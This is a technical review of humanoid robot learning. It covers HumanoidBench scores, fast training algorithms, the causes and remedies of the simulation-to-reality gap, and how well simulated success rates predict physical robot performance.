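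Training became much faster with *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), which solved a range of HumanoidBench tasks in under three hours on a single graphics processor. FastTD3 is a tuned version of an older algorithm, TD3, which trains the policy alongside a second network called the critic. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given movement, and training shifts the policy towards movements with high estimates. TD3 also stores past attempts and learns from them repeatedly, whereas PPO, the usual algorithm for training robots in simulation, discards them after each round of updates.

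Seo and colleagues ran many simulations in parallel and trained on 32,768 stored turns at a time. Their critic predicted a range of possible future rewards instead of a single number. They claim only that the combination is simple and works well, not that any of these ideas is new.

Papers use different tasks and different amounts of training, so it is difficult to name a single best result for 2026. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) both report detailed scores for the robot with hands after a million simulated steps. The table compares the best average return in those two papers with the best from 2024.

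| Task | Threshold | Best in 2024 | Best in the two 2026 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sit (easier version) | 750 | 891 | 942 |
| Crawl | 700 | 957 | 958 |
| Pole | 700 | 658 | 833 |
| Balance (easier version) | 800 | 62 | 407 |
| Slide | 700 | 437 | 285 |
| Stair | 700 | 131 | 288 |
| Hurdle | 700 | 126 | 179 |
| Maze | 1,200 | 272 | 317 |
| Door | 600 | 275 | 320 |
| Bookshelf (easier version) | 2,000 | 840 | 838 |

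Most of the 2026 scores are far below the thresholds, but this doesn't prove that the tasks are beyond current algorithms. In 2024, DreamerV3 trained for ten million steps, ten times as many as in the 2026 runs, which probably explains its higher score on the slide task. Some low scores may also reflect faults in the benchmark. *MVR* (2026) kept only nine tasks, excluding those it considered poorly designed, such as powerlift, where it found no suitable reward for lifting the barbell.

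The Galbot Team took the division of labour further by having OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra direct policies that could already walk and reach, much as a person might steer a robot with a joystick. Astra received camera images, but also the exact state of the simulation, the layout of the task and written guidance. Its average score over two episodes per task reached the threshold on six of 30 tasks: standing, walking, crawling, pushing, the maze and the easier version of sitting. On the maze it scored 1,359 points, compared with 272 for the best algorithm in 2024.

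Tasks that combine contact with movement remained difficult. Astra turned the door handle but never opened the door far enough to walk through. On the stairs, the robot fell in one episode and retreated in the other. It dropped the cubes and the window wiper early, and it scored zero in the kitchen. Two episodes per task are too few to estimate how often these failures would happen, but they resemble those that Sferrazza and colleagues described in 2024.

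Speed is another obstacle to using such a system on a physical robot. In a separate walking test, where Astra had to specify the motion of the whole body, 30 seconds of movement required 250 calls to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each. The simulator paused the physics during these calls, which took more than two and a half hours in total. Steering a robot that can already walk should need fewer calls, but a physical humanoid can't be paused while it is losing its balance.

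### The same reward can produce different walks

FastTD3's most important result for safety came from MuJoCo Playground, a collection of simulated tasks separate from HumanoidBench. Seo and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree G1 to walk there, using a reward function that engineers had tuned for PPO. The robot learned to walk naturally with PPO, but with FastTD3 and the same reward function it walked with abrupt arm movements. Seo and colleagues judged the FastTD3 result unfit for a physical robot.

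They then strengthened the penalties in the reward function until FastTD3 produced a smooth walk. With the same penalties, PPO learned slowly, and the robot walked too slowly to be useful.

| Algorithm | Reward tuned for PPO | Reward tuned for FastTD3 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Natural walk | Walks too slowly |
| FastTD3 | Abrupt arm movements | Smooth, stable walk |

The likely explanation is that many ways of walking can earn a similar return under the same reward function, and the algorithm affects which of them the robot learns. When engineers tune a reward function for PPO, they add penalties for the bad habits they see, which are the ones PPO tends to produce. Another algorithm may produce a different one that nobody thought to penalise.

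Seo and colleagues conclude that the return "may not capture the practical usefulness of learned policies". Their evidence is limited because they studied one robot and judged its walk by eye. But HumanoidBench's walking reward could have the same problem, because it has no penalty for jerky movement and wasted effort lowers the score by at most a fifth. A robot could swing its arms hard enough to hit someone beside it and still score well above 700.

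Seo and colleagues also trained a policy with FastTD3 and ran it on a physical robot, a Booster T1. They trained it in MuJoCo Playground, not HumanoidBench, with a reward function designed for the T1. The policy controlled only 12 joints, while the arms and waist stayed fixed. The demonstration is evidence that FastTD3 can train a usable walking policy, but it doesn't show how a policy with a high HumanoidBench score would behave on hardware, since the robot, the reward and the number of joints were all different.

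### Physical humanoids after 15 minutes of training

By December 2025 the same group had removed the restriction to 12 joints. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained policies to control all the joints of the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. Training took 15 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. They used FastTD3 and FastSAC, their similarly sped-up version of SAC.

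The training differs from HumanoidBench's walking task in ways that matter on a physical robot. The policy has to follow changing commands for speed and direction, and in a fifth of cases the command is to stand still. The simulator varies the robot's mass, the friction of the ground, how strongly the motors respond and the delay before a command takes effect. It also includes rough terrain and pushes the robot every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in the hardest setting.

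The reward function has fewer than ten terms, while earlier ones often had more than 20. The robot earns reward for following the commands it is given and for each time step in which it stays up. It loses reward for tilting its torso, crossing its feet or abruptly changing its motor commands, and these penalties grow as training progresses. An episode ends when any part of the body other than the feet touches the ground. The penalty on abrupt changes is meant to prevent the kind of movement that made the earlier FastTD3 walk unusable.

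In a second set of experiments, the robot learned to copy recorded human movements. This took more computing power, with four larger graphics processors and 16,384 parallel simulations. A physical G1 then performed a dance lasting more than two minutes, lifted a box and pushed an object. The demonstrations are impressive, but a video of a completed dance doesn't show how often the robot fails. The learning curves, which show how well the policies follow their commands, come from simulation.

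Fast training can still contribute to safety. As Seo and colleagues describe, engineers usually train a policy, try it on the robot, find an error in the simulation, correct it and train again. If each round takes 15 minutes instead of a day, they can fix more of the problems they find. They still have to find them, though, and each trial involves a heavy machine that may fall. The reward function also has no term for nearby people or objects, so the person or program sending the commands has to keep the robot away from them.

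### A benchmark for algorithms

Sferrazza and colleagues built HumanoidBench to speed up research on algorithms, and they say that transfer to physical robots was not their focus. They never claimed that it could certify robots, so it would be unfair to criticise it for failing to do so. Some of its simplifications are sensible for algorithm research. Exact object positions, for example, let researchers study control without also having to solve vision.

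The benchmark has probably helped researchers develop faster algorithms. In 2024, algorithms took two days to learn a few tasks. A later one needed under three hours, and the same line of work led to the policies for physical robots that were trained in 15 minutes. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cut the time needed to train a walking policy for a physical G1 from hours to minutes. *WarpSAC* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which included HumanoidBench among eight families of tasks, went from the start of training to a walking G1 in 35 minutes, about a third less time than with FlashSAC. It is hard to say how much of this progress is due to HumanoidBench, because researchers developed these algorithms on several benchmarks at once.

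The best algorithm on HumanoidBench may also not be the best one for training a physical robot. HumanoidBench does not support running its simulations in parallel on a graphics processor, while the simulators used to train physical robots run thousands at a time on one. Wu and colleagues found that some techniques help when simulated experience is scarce but hinder learning when it is plentiful.

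Researchers tend to compare algorithms on HumanoidBench but use other tasks for experiments on robots. *Fast World Planner* (2026), for example, compares algorithms on 14 HumanoidBench tasks, but its robot experiments use two separate walking tasks designed for Unitree robots. If a manufacturer quotes a HumanoidBench score for a humanoid, a buyer should ask which policy produced it, because the robot probably runs a different one.

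## Why do robots behave differently outside the simulator, and how far can this be corrected?

A simulator is a simplified copy of a robot and its surroundings, so the same command can have different effects in simulation and on the physical robot. Engineers can correct much of the difference once they have measured it. In recent experiments, these corrections made moderate but useful improvements to the physical robots' performance. They work best for walking, and least well for handling unfamiliar objects and for events that nobody measured or thought to simulate.

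Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes of the gap between simulated and physical robots into four groups: dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design. Any of these can make a robot drop a bottle, and each needs a different remedy.

### Dynamics: contact, flexing parts and falling voltage

Contact is a major source of error. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and two surfaces can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. To stay fast, simulators model contact at a few points, or as springs and dampers, with a simplified rule for friction. A grasp that was secure in simulation may therefore slip or wobble on the physical robot.

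Simulators also usually treat robots and objects as perfectly rigid, but a real arm bends and vibrates under a load, and a soft plastic bottle deforms when gripped. Simulators check for collisions using simplified shapes, so a real arm can hit a handle or rim that the simplified shape leaves out.

Other differences develop over time. A motor's maximum torque depends on the battery's voltage, which drops under load and varies with the battery's temperature and age. Few simulators model this, so a mobile robot might fall short in the afternoon on a jump it made that morning. Wear also loosens the joints, and heat changes how the motors and sensors perform. As a result, the same policy can slowly get worse, or new vibrations can appear.

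Even with the right equations, the simulator may have the wrong values for mass or friction. Suppose a gripper with two flat, vertical fingers lifts a bottle of mass m. Each finger presses with force N, and the coefficient of friction is μ. To lift the bottle with acceleration a without slipping, the grip must satisfy

$$2\mu N \ge m(g + a)$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a half-kilogram bottle and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, friction must supply 5.9 newtons. In the simulator μ is 0.5, and the policy has learned to press with 8 newtons per finger. Friction can then supply up to 8 newtons, about a third more than necessary.

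The real bottle is wet, and μ is only 0.35. Friction can supply 5.6 newtons, which is enough to hold the bottle still but not to lift it that fast. If the arm accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then moves at a steady speed, the bottle slides about 4 centimetres down through the fingers. It falls if they gripped it less than that distance from the top. At a μ of 0.4, a fifth below the simulator's value, the bottle wouldn't have slipped.

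### Sensing: lenses, depth and noise

Simple rendering software treats a camera as an ideal pinhole and leaves out lens flare, coloured fringes and the distortion that appears when a moving camera records an image line by line. Real depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view, lose readings in the shadows behind objects, and other light in the room can interfere with them. Many simulated depth images include neither the missing readings nor the interference.

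Simulators often imitate sensor noise by adding a random error of fixed average size to each reading. Real noise depends on the scene. Depth errors, for example, vary with distance and surface, and successive errors tend to be similar. A policy can average out independent errors over several images, but averaging doesn't help if a bottle appears a centimetre too far left in every image. If sunlight causes this error, the gripper might miss the bottle whenever the sun reaches the table but work well for the rest of the day.

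### Actuation: motor lag, backlash and firmware

Most simulated motors immediately produce exactly the torque requested. Real motors need time to build up torque, and very small commands may not move them at all. Gears have some play, called backlash, so a joint pauses briefly when its motor reverses.

The policy's commands also pass through other software before they reach the motor, often the manufacturer's firmware, which users usually can't inspect. This software may smooth the commands, limit how fast they change, or cap the current to protect the motor. This can make movement late or jerky at high speed, and cause jitter or dead spots during slow, precise work.

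In a walking robot, even a short delay can put a foot in the wrong place. If the foot moves at speed v and a command takes effect later than in the simulator by a time τ, the position error is roughly

$$\Delta x = v\,\tau$$

Suppose the foot swings forward at 2 metres per second and the extra delay is 20 milliseconds, which is one control cycle for a policy that runs 50 times a second. The foot travels an extra 4 centimetres before the command takes effect. If it was meant to start rising 3 centimetres before the edge of a stair, it hits the stair instead. This assumes that the foot's speed stays constant during the delay and that the policy doesn't compensate.

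A policy can learn to compensate for a delay that is present during training, so the danger comes from delays that training left out or got wrong. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) analysed simulated recordings of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, in which the joints trailed their commands by about 80 milliseconds. The robot trotted for a total of 200 seconds without falling.

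### System design and simulated people

Messages between the parts of a simulated robot normally arrive complete and on time. On a physical robot, some arrive late or not at all, and after a long interruption the robot may slow to a safe stop. If the simulator doesn't reproduce these delays and stops, the policy won't have been trained to restart from a half-finished movement, so the robot may freeze or jerk.

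Safeguards can also widen the reality gap. Engineers often give a physical robot "virtual walls", software limits that keep the arm inside a permitted area. A policy trained without these limits may keep driving the arm towards a point it can't reach. Engineers can correct this by adding the same limits to the simulator, since removing them from the robot would be dangerous.

Simulators can do some things that physical tests cannot. A simulator can start an episode with a bottle at an exact position, even already moving at a chosen speed. It can also base the reward on exact contact information that no physical sensor provides. Physical trials therefore start from different situations, and staff may have to score them differently.

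Simulated people are especially crude. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, they typically follow set movement patterns with basic reactions to the robot. If a simulated worker always steps back when the arm approaches, a policy trained beside this worker can learn to reach straight through the space where the worker was standing. A real worker who is looking the other way won't step back. Better contact physics would not fix this, because the error is in the model of human behaviour.

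### How training exploits a simulator's errors

Reinforcement learning can favour behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. If a policy's simulated return is its real return plus an error,

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

then a policy can score highly because it is good or because e, the error in its favour, is large. Training looks for the highest total, so it tends to find policies that benefit from errors. A longer search can make this worse, because it gives training more chances to find a fault that pays.

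Singh encountered a related problem with the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts the ANYmal D robot's next state and can replace a physics engine during training. Singh trained new versions of the network, trained walking policies inside them, and tested the policies in a MuJoCo model of the robot. Policies from every network trained from scratch either fell or stood still.

One possible reason is that the recordings used to train the networks contained no falls. A separate part of the network predicts when the robot has fallen, but it trains only on recorded states, so a policy can reach a state that would be a fall in a physics engine without the network predicting one.

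Singh's study also shows that a simulator can become more accurate on average and still become worse for training. Singh took the developers' released model and trained 18 copies of it further. All 18 predicted the robot's movement better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced failing policies. The original model did produce walking policies, so these results are not evidence that the published system fails. Singh's networks also learned from about 0.13% as much data as the developers reported using, and the study involved no physical robot.

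Simulator errors can also make a good policy look bad. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that correctly placed a can in a basket. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within one physics step, although the robot wasn't touching it, and it flew out. In such episodes, the physics engine, PhysX, wrongly detected an overlap of about 2 centimetres between objects and thin container walls and pushed them apart at once. After the researchers corrected the threshold that caused this error, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on five container tasks, up from 89.

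LIBERO, which runs on MuJoCo, had far fewer of these ejections. Zhou and colleagues found them in only 2 of 400 episodes. They also found that 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting states put objects partly inside the floor or table. The overlap hardly affected the score, because the objects came to rest before the policy acted.

On another benchmark, RoboLab, they found objects that stuck to an open gripper. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator could learn to rely on that fault. Such false successes are worse for safety than false failures because they make a developer more likely to put the policy on a physical robot.

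### System identification

The most direct remedy for wrong values is *system identification*, which means measuring the physical robot and adjusting the simulator to match. Engineers record the robot's commands and movements, replay the commands in the simulator, and compare the two paths. One measure of the mismatch is the replay error

$$E = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\| s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}} \right\|^2$$

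where s is the state at each of T time steps. They then search for the masses, friction values, delays and motor settings that make E small.

However, different simulator settings can produce the same movement. When a robot pushes a block across a table at a steady speed, the resistance is μmg, so a 1-kilogram block with a friction coefficient of 0.4 resists as much as a 2-kilogram block with a coefficient of 0.2. A simulator with the wrong pair of values would still reproduce the push, but its prediction of the force needed to lift the block could be wrong by a factor of two. A second experiment, such as weighing the block, would show which pair is correct.

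System identification can't correct for physics that the simulator's equations leave out. For example, no friction value makes a simulated rigid bottle behave like a soft one. The measured values also become less accurate as the robot wears.

The results of calibrating one simulator may not carry over to another. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), from the robot maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin, argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that differences between physics engines can make it hard for a robotics team to switch from the one it has calibrated.

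They also argue that a realistic simulator can make a large humanoid harder to train. Training begins with random joint movements, and a heavy robot needs stiff motor settings to hold itself up. If every length grows by a factor c, they estimate that the required stiffness grows as c⁴ but the available torque only as c³. A robot twice as tall would need 16 times the stiffness but have only 8 times the torque, so random movements would quickly push its motors to their limits.

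One solution is to train a first policy in an idealised simulator with gentler settings and no delay. A second policy then learns to reproduce the resulting movements in a realistic simulator. Researchers used this method to train a walking policy for Apptronik's Apollo humanoid and ran it on the physical robot, but they report no success rates, so it's hard to judge how much the method helps.

### Learned corrections and actuator models

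When the equations themselves are wrong, engineers can train a neural network to correct the simulator. Some networks adjust the simulator's predicted state. The network in *ASAP*, by Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), adjusts the commands instead:

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\ a_t + \pi^{\Delta}(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

Here f_sim is the simulator's rule for the next state, a is the policy's command, and π^Δ is the learned correction. If the simulated motors are too strong, for example, the correction reduces the commands to the legs until the simulated robot jumps no higher than the real one. The policy then trains further in the corrected simulator. It runs on the physical robot without the correction, because the real motors are already weaker.

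Gao and colleagues compared the learned correction with system identification, using a second simulator in place of the real world. After one second of replayed commands, the average position error was 80.8 millimetres with neither method, 77.6 with system identification and 37.9 with the learned correction. Their version of system identification adjusted the robot's mass, centre of mass and motor settings, which apparently couldn't account for most of the difference between the two simulators.

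They also tested ASAP on a physical Unitree G1, which is about 1.35 metres tall. Further training with the correction reduced the average position error during a kick from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres, or 18%. For a one-leg balance, which was not used to train the correction, the error fell from 159 to 112 millimetres, or 30%. These are real gains, but the group chose two movements with an obvious performance gap, and on the physical robot they compared ASAP only with the uncorrected policy. The remaining error of 112 millimetres is also large for a robot near a person or a shelf.

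Collecting the data overheated the robots' motors, and two robots broke. A correction for all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recorded movements, so Gao and colleagues recorded 100 and corrected only the four ankle joints. Tracking the robot also required a motion-capture system, which most workplaces don't have.

A learned actuator model is a narrower correction that replaces the simulator's ideal motor with a network trained on recordings of how the real motor responds to commands. Singh notes that such models have closed part of the gap for ANYmal robots. They account for lag, backlash and the effects of firmware without requiring access to the firmware. They don't correct for a slippery bottle or a misleading camera image, and they can become outdated when a motor wears or the manufacturer changes its software.

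### Domain randomisation and its price

With domain randomisation, engineers don't need to know the exact friction or delay. In symbols, training looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J_{\xi}(\pi)\big]$$

where ξ is the list of properties that vary, and p(ξ) is how often each combination occurs. The engineers choose both. The method can address all four groups of causes, as long as they can put a property on the list and choose a range that includes its real value.

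Training a policy on varied conditions tends to make it cautious. Suppose training varies the bottle's friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.7, with the same lift as before. At 0.7, each finger needs to press with 4.2 newtons, but at 0.3 it needs almost 10. If the policy can't detect the friction, it must use about 10 newtons every time, which might crush a paper cup. In a walking robot, this caution often produces a slow or stiff gait. Some policies can be less cautious because they estimate the conditions from the robot's recent movements and adapt, though they may not be able to respond to a slip until it has started.

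Morgenstein and colleagues claim that domain randomisation has fallen out of practice in favour of careful measurement. That seems too strong, since Seo and colleagues relied on randomisation for their 15-minute humanoid training in December 2025, and Gao and colleagues used a basic form in the first stage of ASAP. The two remedies also work well together, because engineers can measure what they can and then randomise over the values that remain uncertain. For the pushed block, they would vary mass and friction together so that their product always matches the measured resistance.

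### Rebuilding a real scene in simulation

Engineers can reduce errors in shape and appearance by building the simulation from images of the place where the robot will work. Software reconstructs the geometry from several photographs, or estimates an object's shape from one. Other methods generate realistic views from new camera positions. The arm can then practise in simulation with copies of the actual shelf and basket, under similar lighting.

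The software must also work out how things move. A photograph of a closed cupboard may not reveal which side the hinge is on, and Aljalbout and colleagues report that methods for inferring moving parts from images still leave a considerable gap. Images give little information about a bottle's weight or how slippery its surface is, so engineers still need physical measurements or domain randomisation. A reconstruction also becomes outdated when somebody rearranges the shelf. The survey gives no figures for how much reconstruction improves physical success rates.

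### Training on simulated and real data together

Another remedy leaves the simulator as it is and mixes its data with demonstrations from the physical robot. *HyperSim* (2026) gives the usual formula for this *co-training*:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{sim}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{real}}$$

Each L measures how far the policy's output is from the demonstrations, and α is the probability of drawing a training example from the simulated set. At α = 1 the policy trains on no real data. The simulated examples add variety, and the real ones record actual camera faults, motor delays and contacts.

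*Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025) compared training on simulated data, real data and both for a physical robot hand that moves objects within its grasp. Averaged over five objects, the success rate was 32.0% with simulated data alone, 54.0% with real data alone and 71.3% with both. For one object, adding more real data eventually stopped helping, and the best success rate was 73.3% with real data alone and 93.3% with both. Simulated data was therefore useful alongside real data, even though it was a poor substitute for it.

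*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) reports the effect of leaving out one component. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on physical robots for a Panda arm moving objects from a counter to a sink and a GR-1 humanoid picking up and placing a cup.

| Robot | Full method | Fewer simulated demonstrations | Cameras not aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda arm | 67 | 53 | 56 |
| GR-1 humanoid | 95 | 75 | 70 |

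The number of simulated demonstrations fell from 10,000 to 500 for the Panda arm and from 1,000 to 100 for the humanoid. "Aligned" means only that the simulated camera's view roughly matched the real one. Skipping that fairly simple step lowered the humanoid's performance by 25 percentage points, more than cutting its simulated demonstrations by 90% did.

The ratio of simulated to real data also matters. The best result came with 99% simulated examples, but at still higher proportions success fell from 95% to 60%. A little real data evidently helps a lot, but the benefit shrinks when it makes up too small a share of the mix.

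Tasks that require precise contact remain difficult. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used 50 real demonstrations and 500 simulated ones to train π0.5 to insert a peg into a hole. When the model learned by imitating both sets together, the physical robot succeeded in 32.5% of attempts. Adding reinforcement learning in simulation, while still training on the real demonstrations, raised this to 42.5%.

### Avoiding the conditions that simulators get wrong

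Some of the easiest remedies change the robot's job or equipment. Moving more slowly reduces the effect of delay and friction errors. If the arm lifted the wet bottle at 1 metre per second squared, friction would have to supply 5.4 newtons, less than the 5.6 available, so the bottle wouldn't slip even with the same simulator and grip. Halving the speed of the foot would halve its position error. But the robot would take longer to do its work, and a walking robot can't slow down in the middle of a fall.

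Aljalbout and colleagues also recommend running the same control software, including filters and safety checks, in the simulator and on the physical robot, which removes many of the differences in system design. Using depth instead of colour images usually narrows the sensing gap, because realistic colour is harder to simulate, although depth cameras have the faults described earlier.

### Why walking transfers more readily than handling objects

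Walking on flat ground varies little from day to day. The robot's body is the main thing to simulate, and engineers can measure it in advance. The feet touch one surface in a regular pattern, and each step can correct errors in the previous one. A robot can often walk without cameras, using only its joint sensors and its sense of balance. The survey *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (Gu, Li et al., 2025) describes flat-ground walking as well explored and mastered.

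A robot that handles objects meets new masses, shapes and surfaces all the time. The number of possible contact states also grows quickly. If each contact point can be separated, sticking or sliding, then n points have

$$3^n$$

combinations. Two feet, treated as single points, have 9. Five fingertips have 243, and with the palm and the table the number rises to 2,187. The simulator has to get the switches between these states right, and Gu and colleagues identify this explosion of contact modes as a central difficulty when robots manipulate objects with their whole bodies.

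Handling objects also usually leaves less margin for error than walking. A foot that lands 2 centimetres off target on a flat floor makes little difference, but a peg that is 2 centimetres off misses the hole. A robot can also recover from a short step with the next one, but it can't try again after dropping and breaking a glass.

This comparison describes typical cases and has exceptions. Robots trained in simulation have assembled parts and solved a Rubik's cube with a robotic hand, while uneven ground and moving obstacles still cause trouble for walking robots. The evidence is also indirect, because ASAP measured position errors and the co-training studies measured success rates on different robots. But the reasons for the difference are well understood, and they suggest that a good result in walking is weak evidence of how well the same robot will handle a bottle.

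### Events that nobody thought to vary

Domain randomisation varies only the properties that engineers choose to vary. Suppose they vary a bottle's mass, friction and position over millions of episodes, but always simulate it standing alone. The policy never practises with a bottle whose label has stuck to the one beside it. When the real arm lifts such a bottle, the second comes too and may fall. Widening the existing ranges wouldn't help, because the simulation would still contain only one bottle.

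*Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (2017) reports that a simple simulator outperformed more detailed ones in training a physical robot to pivot an object in its grip. It argues that even a simple simulator could be enough "as long as the main sources of uncertainty are identified". Engineers therefore need to know what can go wrong, even if they can't model it accurately.

A policy can cope with some events missing from its training if they have a similar effect to something it practised. Engineers often push simulated walking robots at random, which can also prepare them for a gust of wind or a collision with a trolley, because all three disturb the robot's balance in a similar way. If somebody grabs the robot's arm and holds on, the effect is different, and practice with short pushes may make the robot pull harder.

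Simulated tests drawn from the same list of events won't reveal which events are missing from it. Engineers can look for missing events in accident reports and in trials at the robot's workplace, then add them to the simulator. But they may learn of some only when a physical robot fails.

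## How well do simulated scores predict results on physical robots?

Simulated scores can help developers choose between policies, but they don't reliably predict how often a physical robot will fail. In the best recent study, simulated and physical success rates were almost perfectly correlated. In another, a policy put an eggplant in a basket in 90% of simulated episodes but only 14% of physical ones. Both studies used simulators that copy a physical set-up. LIBERO and HumanoidBench don't copy one, so good results from such studies may not apply to them.

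### The case for testing in simulation

*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing OpenVLA with other models on physical robots took more than 2,500 episodes and over 100 hours of human labour. Developers would like to repeat such a comparison every time they change a policy, and in simulation they could do it overnight.

Physical scores are also estimates, and they can drift. Zhou and colleagues automated their physical tests, with one model judging success from camera images and a second policy returning the objects to their places. They ran one policy through the same 50-episode test nine times. The first seven scores stayed within about 10% either way, but after eight hours they began to fall, which the researchers attribute to overheating motors.

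A simulator can be useful without looking realistic. In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to pick up objects after a person or another model marks the point to grasp. They tested it in EgoGym, a MuJoCo simulation with 915 objects that gives up realistic images for speed and variety. The policy succeeded in 79.9% of simulated episodes. On four physical robots, the same policy succeeded in 83.2% (Stretch), 83.0% (XArm), 79.0% (Franka) and 70.0% (UR3e). A version of π0.5 scored 20.9% in simulation and 25.0% on a physical Franka.

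The simulation alone would have been enough for an engineer to tell which policy was better and roughly how good each one was. Cui and colleagues also ran EgoGym during training to notice overfitting and find failures before they used a robot. The percentages matched so closely partly by luck, though, because the simulated and physical tests used different objects and scenes. The single simulated score also couldn't predict how much results would vary between robots. The UR3e did worst because of its short forward reach, and the simulated test apparently used a gripper without an arm, so it couldn't account for reach.

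SIMPLER, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, copies the physical test more closely. The researchers recreate a scene in which people have already tested policies on a physical robot. They build simulated objects to match the real ones, place an image of the real background behind them, and adjust the simulated arm to respond to commands much as the real arm does. They then run policies trained on real demonstrations, without retraining them in the simulator.

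Li and colleagues used the simulator only to test the policy, whereas the usual LIBERO protocol also trains the policy in simulation. They reported a strong correlation between the simulated and physical results, and most later studies have adopted their two measures of agreement.

### Two measures of agreement

The first measure is the *Pearson correlation*. If policy i has a physical success rate x_i and a simulated success rate y_i, it is

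$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relationship, and −1 when they lie on a falling line.

The second, *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), measures how badly a simulator misorders the policies. For each pair of policies, let

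$$V_{ij} = \begin{cases} |x_i - x_j| & \text{if simulation puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For N policies, the measure is then

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j} V_{ij}$$

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) averages each policy's worst misordering, measured as the difference in physical score between the two policies that simulation ranked in the wrong order. Swapping two policies that are 50 percentage points apart on the robot therefore adds much more than swapping two that are one point apart. An MMRV of zero means that simulation misordered no policies whose physical scores differed.

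Suppose five policies succeed in 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20% of physical episodes, and in 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50% of simulated ones. The points lie on a straight line, so r is 1. The policies rank in the same order in both, so the MMRV is 0. But every simulated score is 30 percentage points too high. The best policy fails in 10% of simulated episodes and 40% of physical ones, so a robot handling a thousand bottles a day would fail with about 400 of them rather than the 100 expected from simulation.

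Neither measure can detect this error. Adding the same number to every simulated score leaves the Pearson correlation unchanged, and MMRV uses the simulated scores only to rank the policies.

### Close agreement in recent studies

*Tacinf* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest correlation. The team tested eight variants of a policy for an arm with touch sensors in its fingertips, running 50 simulated episodes and 10 or 20 physical ones per task. The Pearson correlation between average simulated and physical success rates was 0.998, and the MMRV was 0.010, or one percentage point.

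To match the simulator to the physical setup, the researchers scanned the workspace, created a 3D model of each object from a photograph, and replayed recorded demonstrations in the simulator. They adjusted each object's size and position until the simulated grasps and placements matched the real ones. The eight variants also shared a robot and a common design. The result is therefore strong evidence that a well-matched simulator can compare versions of one system, but weaker evidence about unrelated policies or tasks that nobody has yet demonstrated on the robot.

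Another simulator, PolaRiS, also starts from a real scene. According to Wu and colleagues, it combines a neural reconstruction of the scene with further training of the policy on simulated data.

Some groups replace the physics engine with a neural network that predicts camera images. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on about 600 recorded episodes per task, which took one person around six hours to collect. The network predicts the next image from recent images and the robot's commands. The policy uses that image to choose new commands, and the cycle repeats. This method can work for ropes and piles of small objects, which ordinary physics simulators model poorly.

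Wang and colleagues tested four kinds of policy, at several stages of training, on four tasks. Each policy started from the same 20 positions in the learned simulator and on the physical robot. They found that simulated and physical scores were strongly correlated on all four tasks, but on three of them the policies tended to score slightly higher in simulation. They argue that this bias doesn't matter much for choosing a policy, since one that does substantially better in the simulator will probably also do better on the robot.

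That seems reasonable for the situations they tested, but the starting positions came from the same range as the network's training data. If the recordings never include a mug falling off the table, the network has little basis for predicting what happens next. Singh's learned simulator for a four-legged robot had a similar limitation because its training recordings contained no falls. Predicted images also don't show contact forces, so a tester can see that the gripper has closed on the mug but not how hard it is squeezing.

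### X2Real compares tasks, not policies

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulator with 44 tasks. To check it against reality, the company built simulated copies of eight physical tasks set in a green-walled test booth, matching the lighting, objects and robot. It also tuned the simulated arm's controller until the arm followed recorded movements to within millimetres. It then ran one policy, Wall-OSS-0.5, both in the simulator and on the physical robot. The policy had learned only from physical demonstrations.

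Because there was only one policy, each point in the correlation is a task. The result shows whether the same tasks are difficult in both settings, but not whether the simulator would rank different policies correctly. X Square Robot reports results for success rate and a progress score that gives credit for partly completed tasks.

| Tasks | Correlation for success rate | Correlation for progress score |
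|---|---|---|
| Five general tasks | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| All eight, including three precision tasks | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The company's main result, a correlation of 0.84, is for progress. The correlation for success rate, which is closer to what a buyer would want to know, is 0.74.

Both figures are also uncertain because they come from few tasks. Under a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to nearly 1 for a correlation of 0.96 from five points, and from about 0.1 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.74 from eight points. The physical comparison covers only eight tasks, mostly with rigid objects, so it gives little information about the rest of the benchmark, which includes tool use and a moving base.

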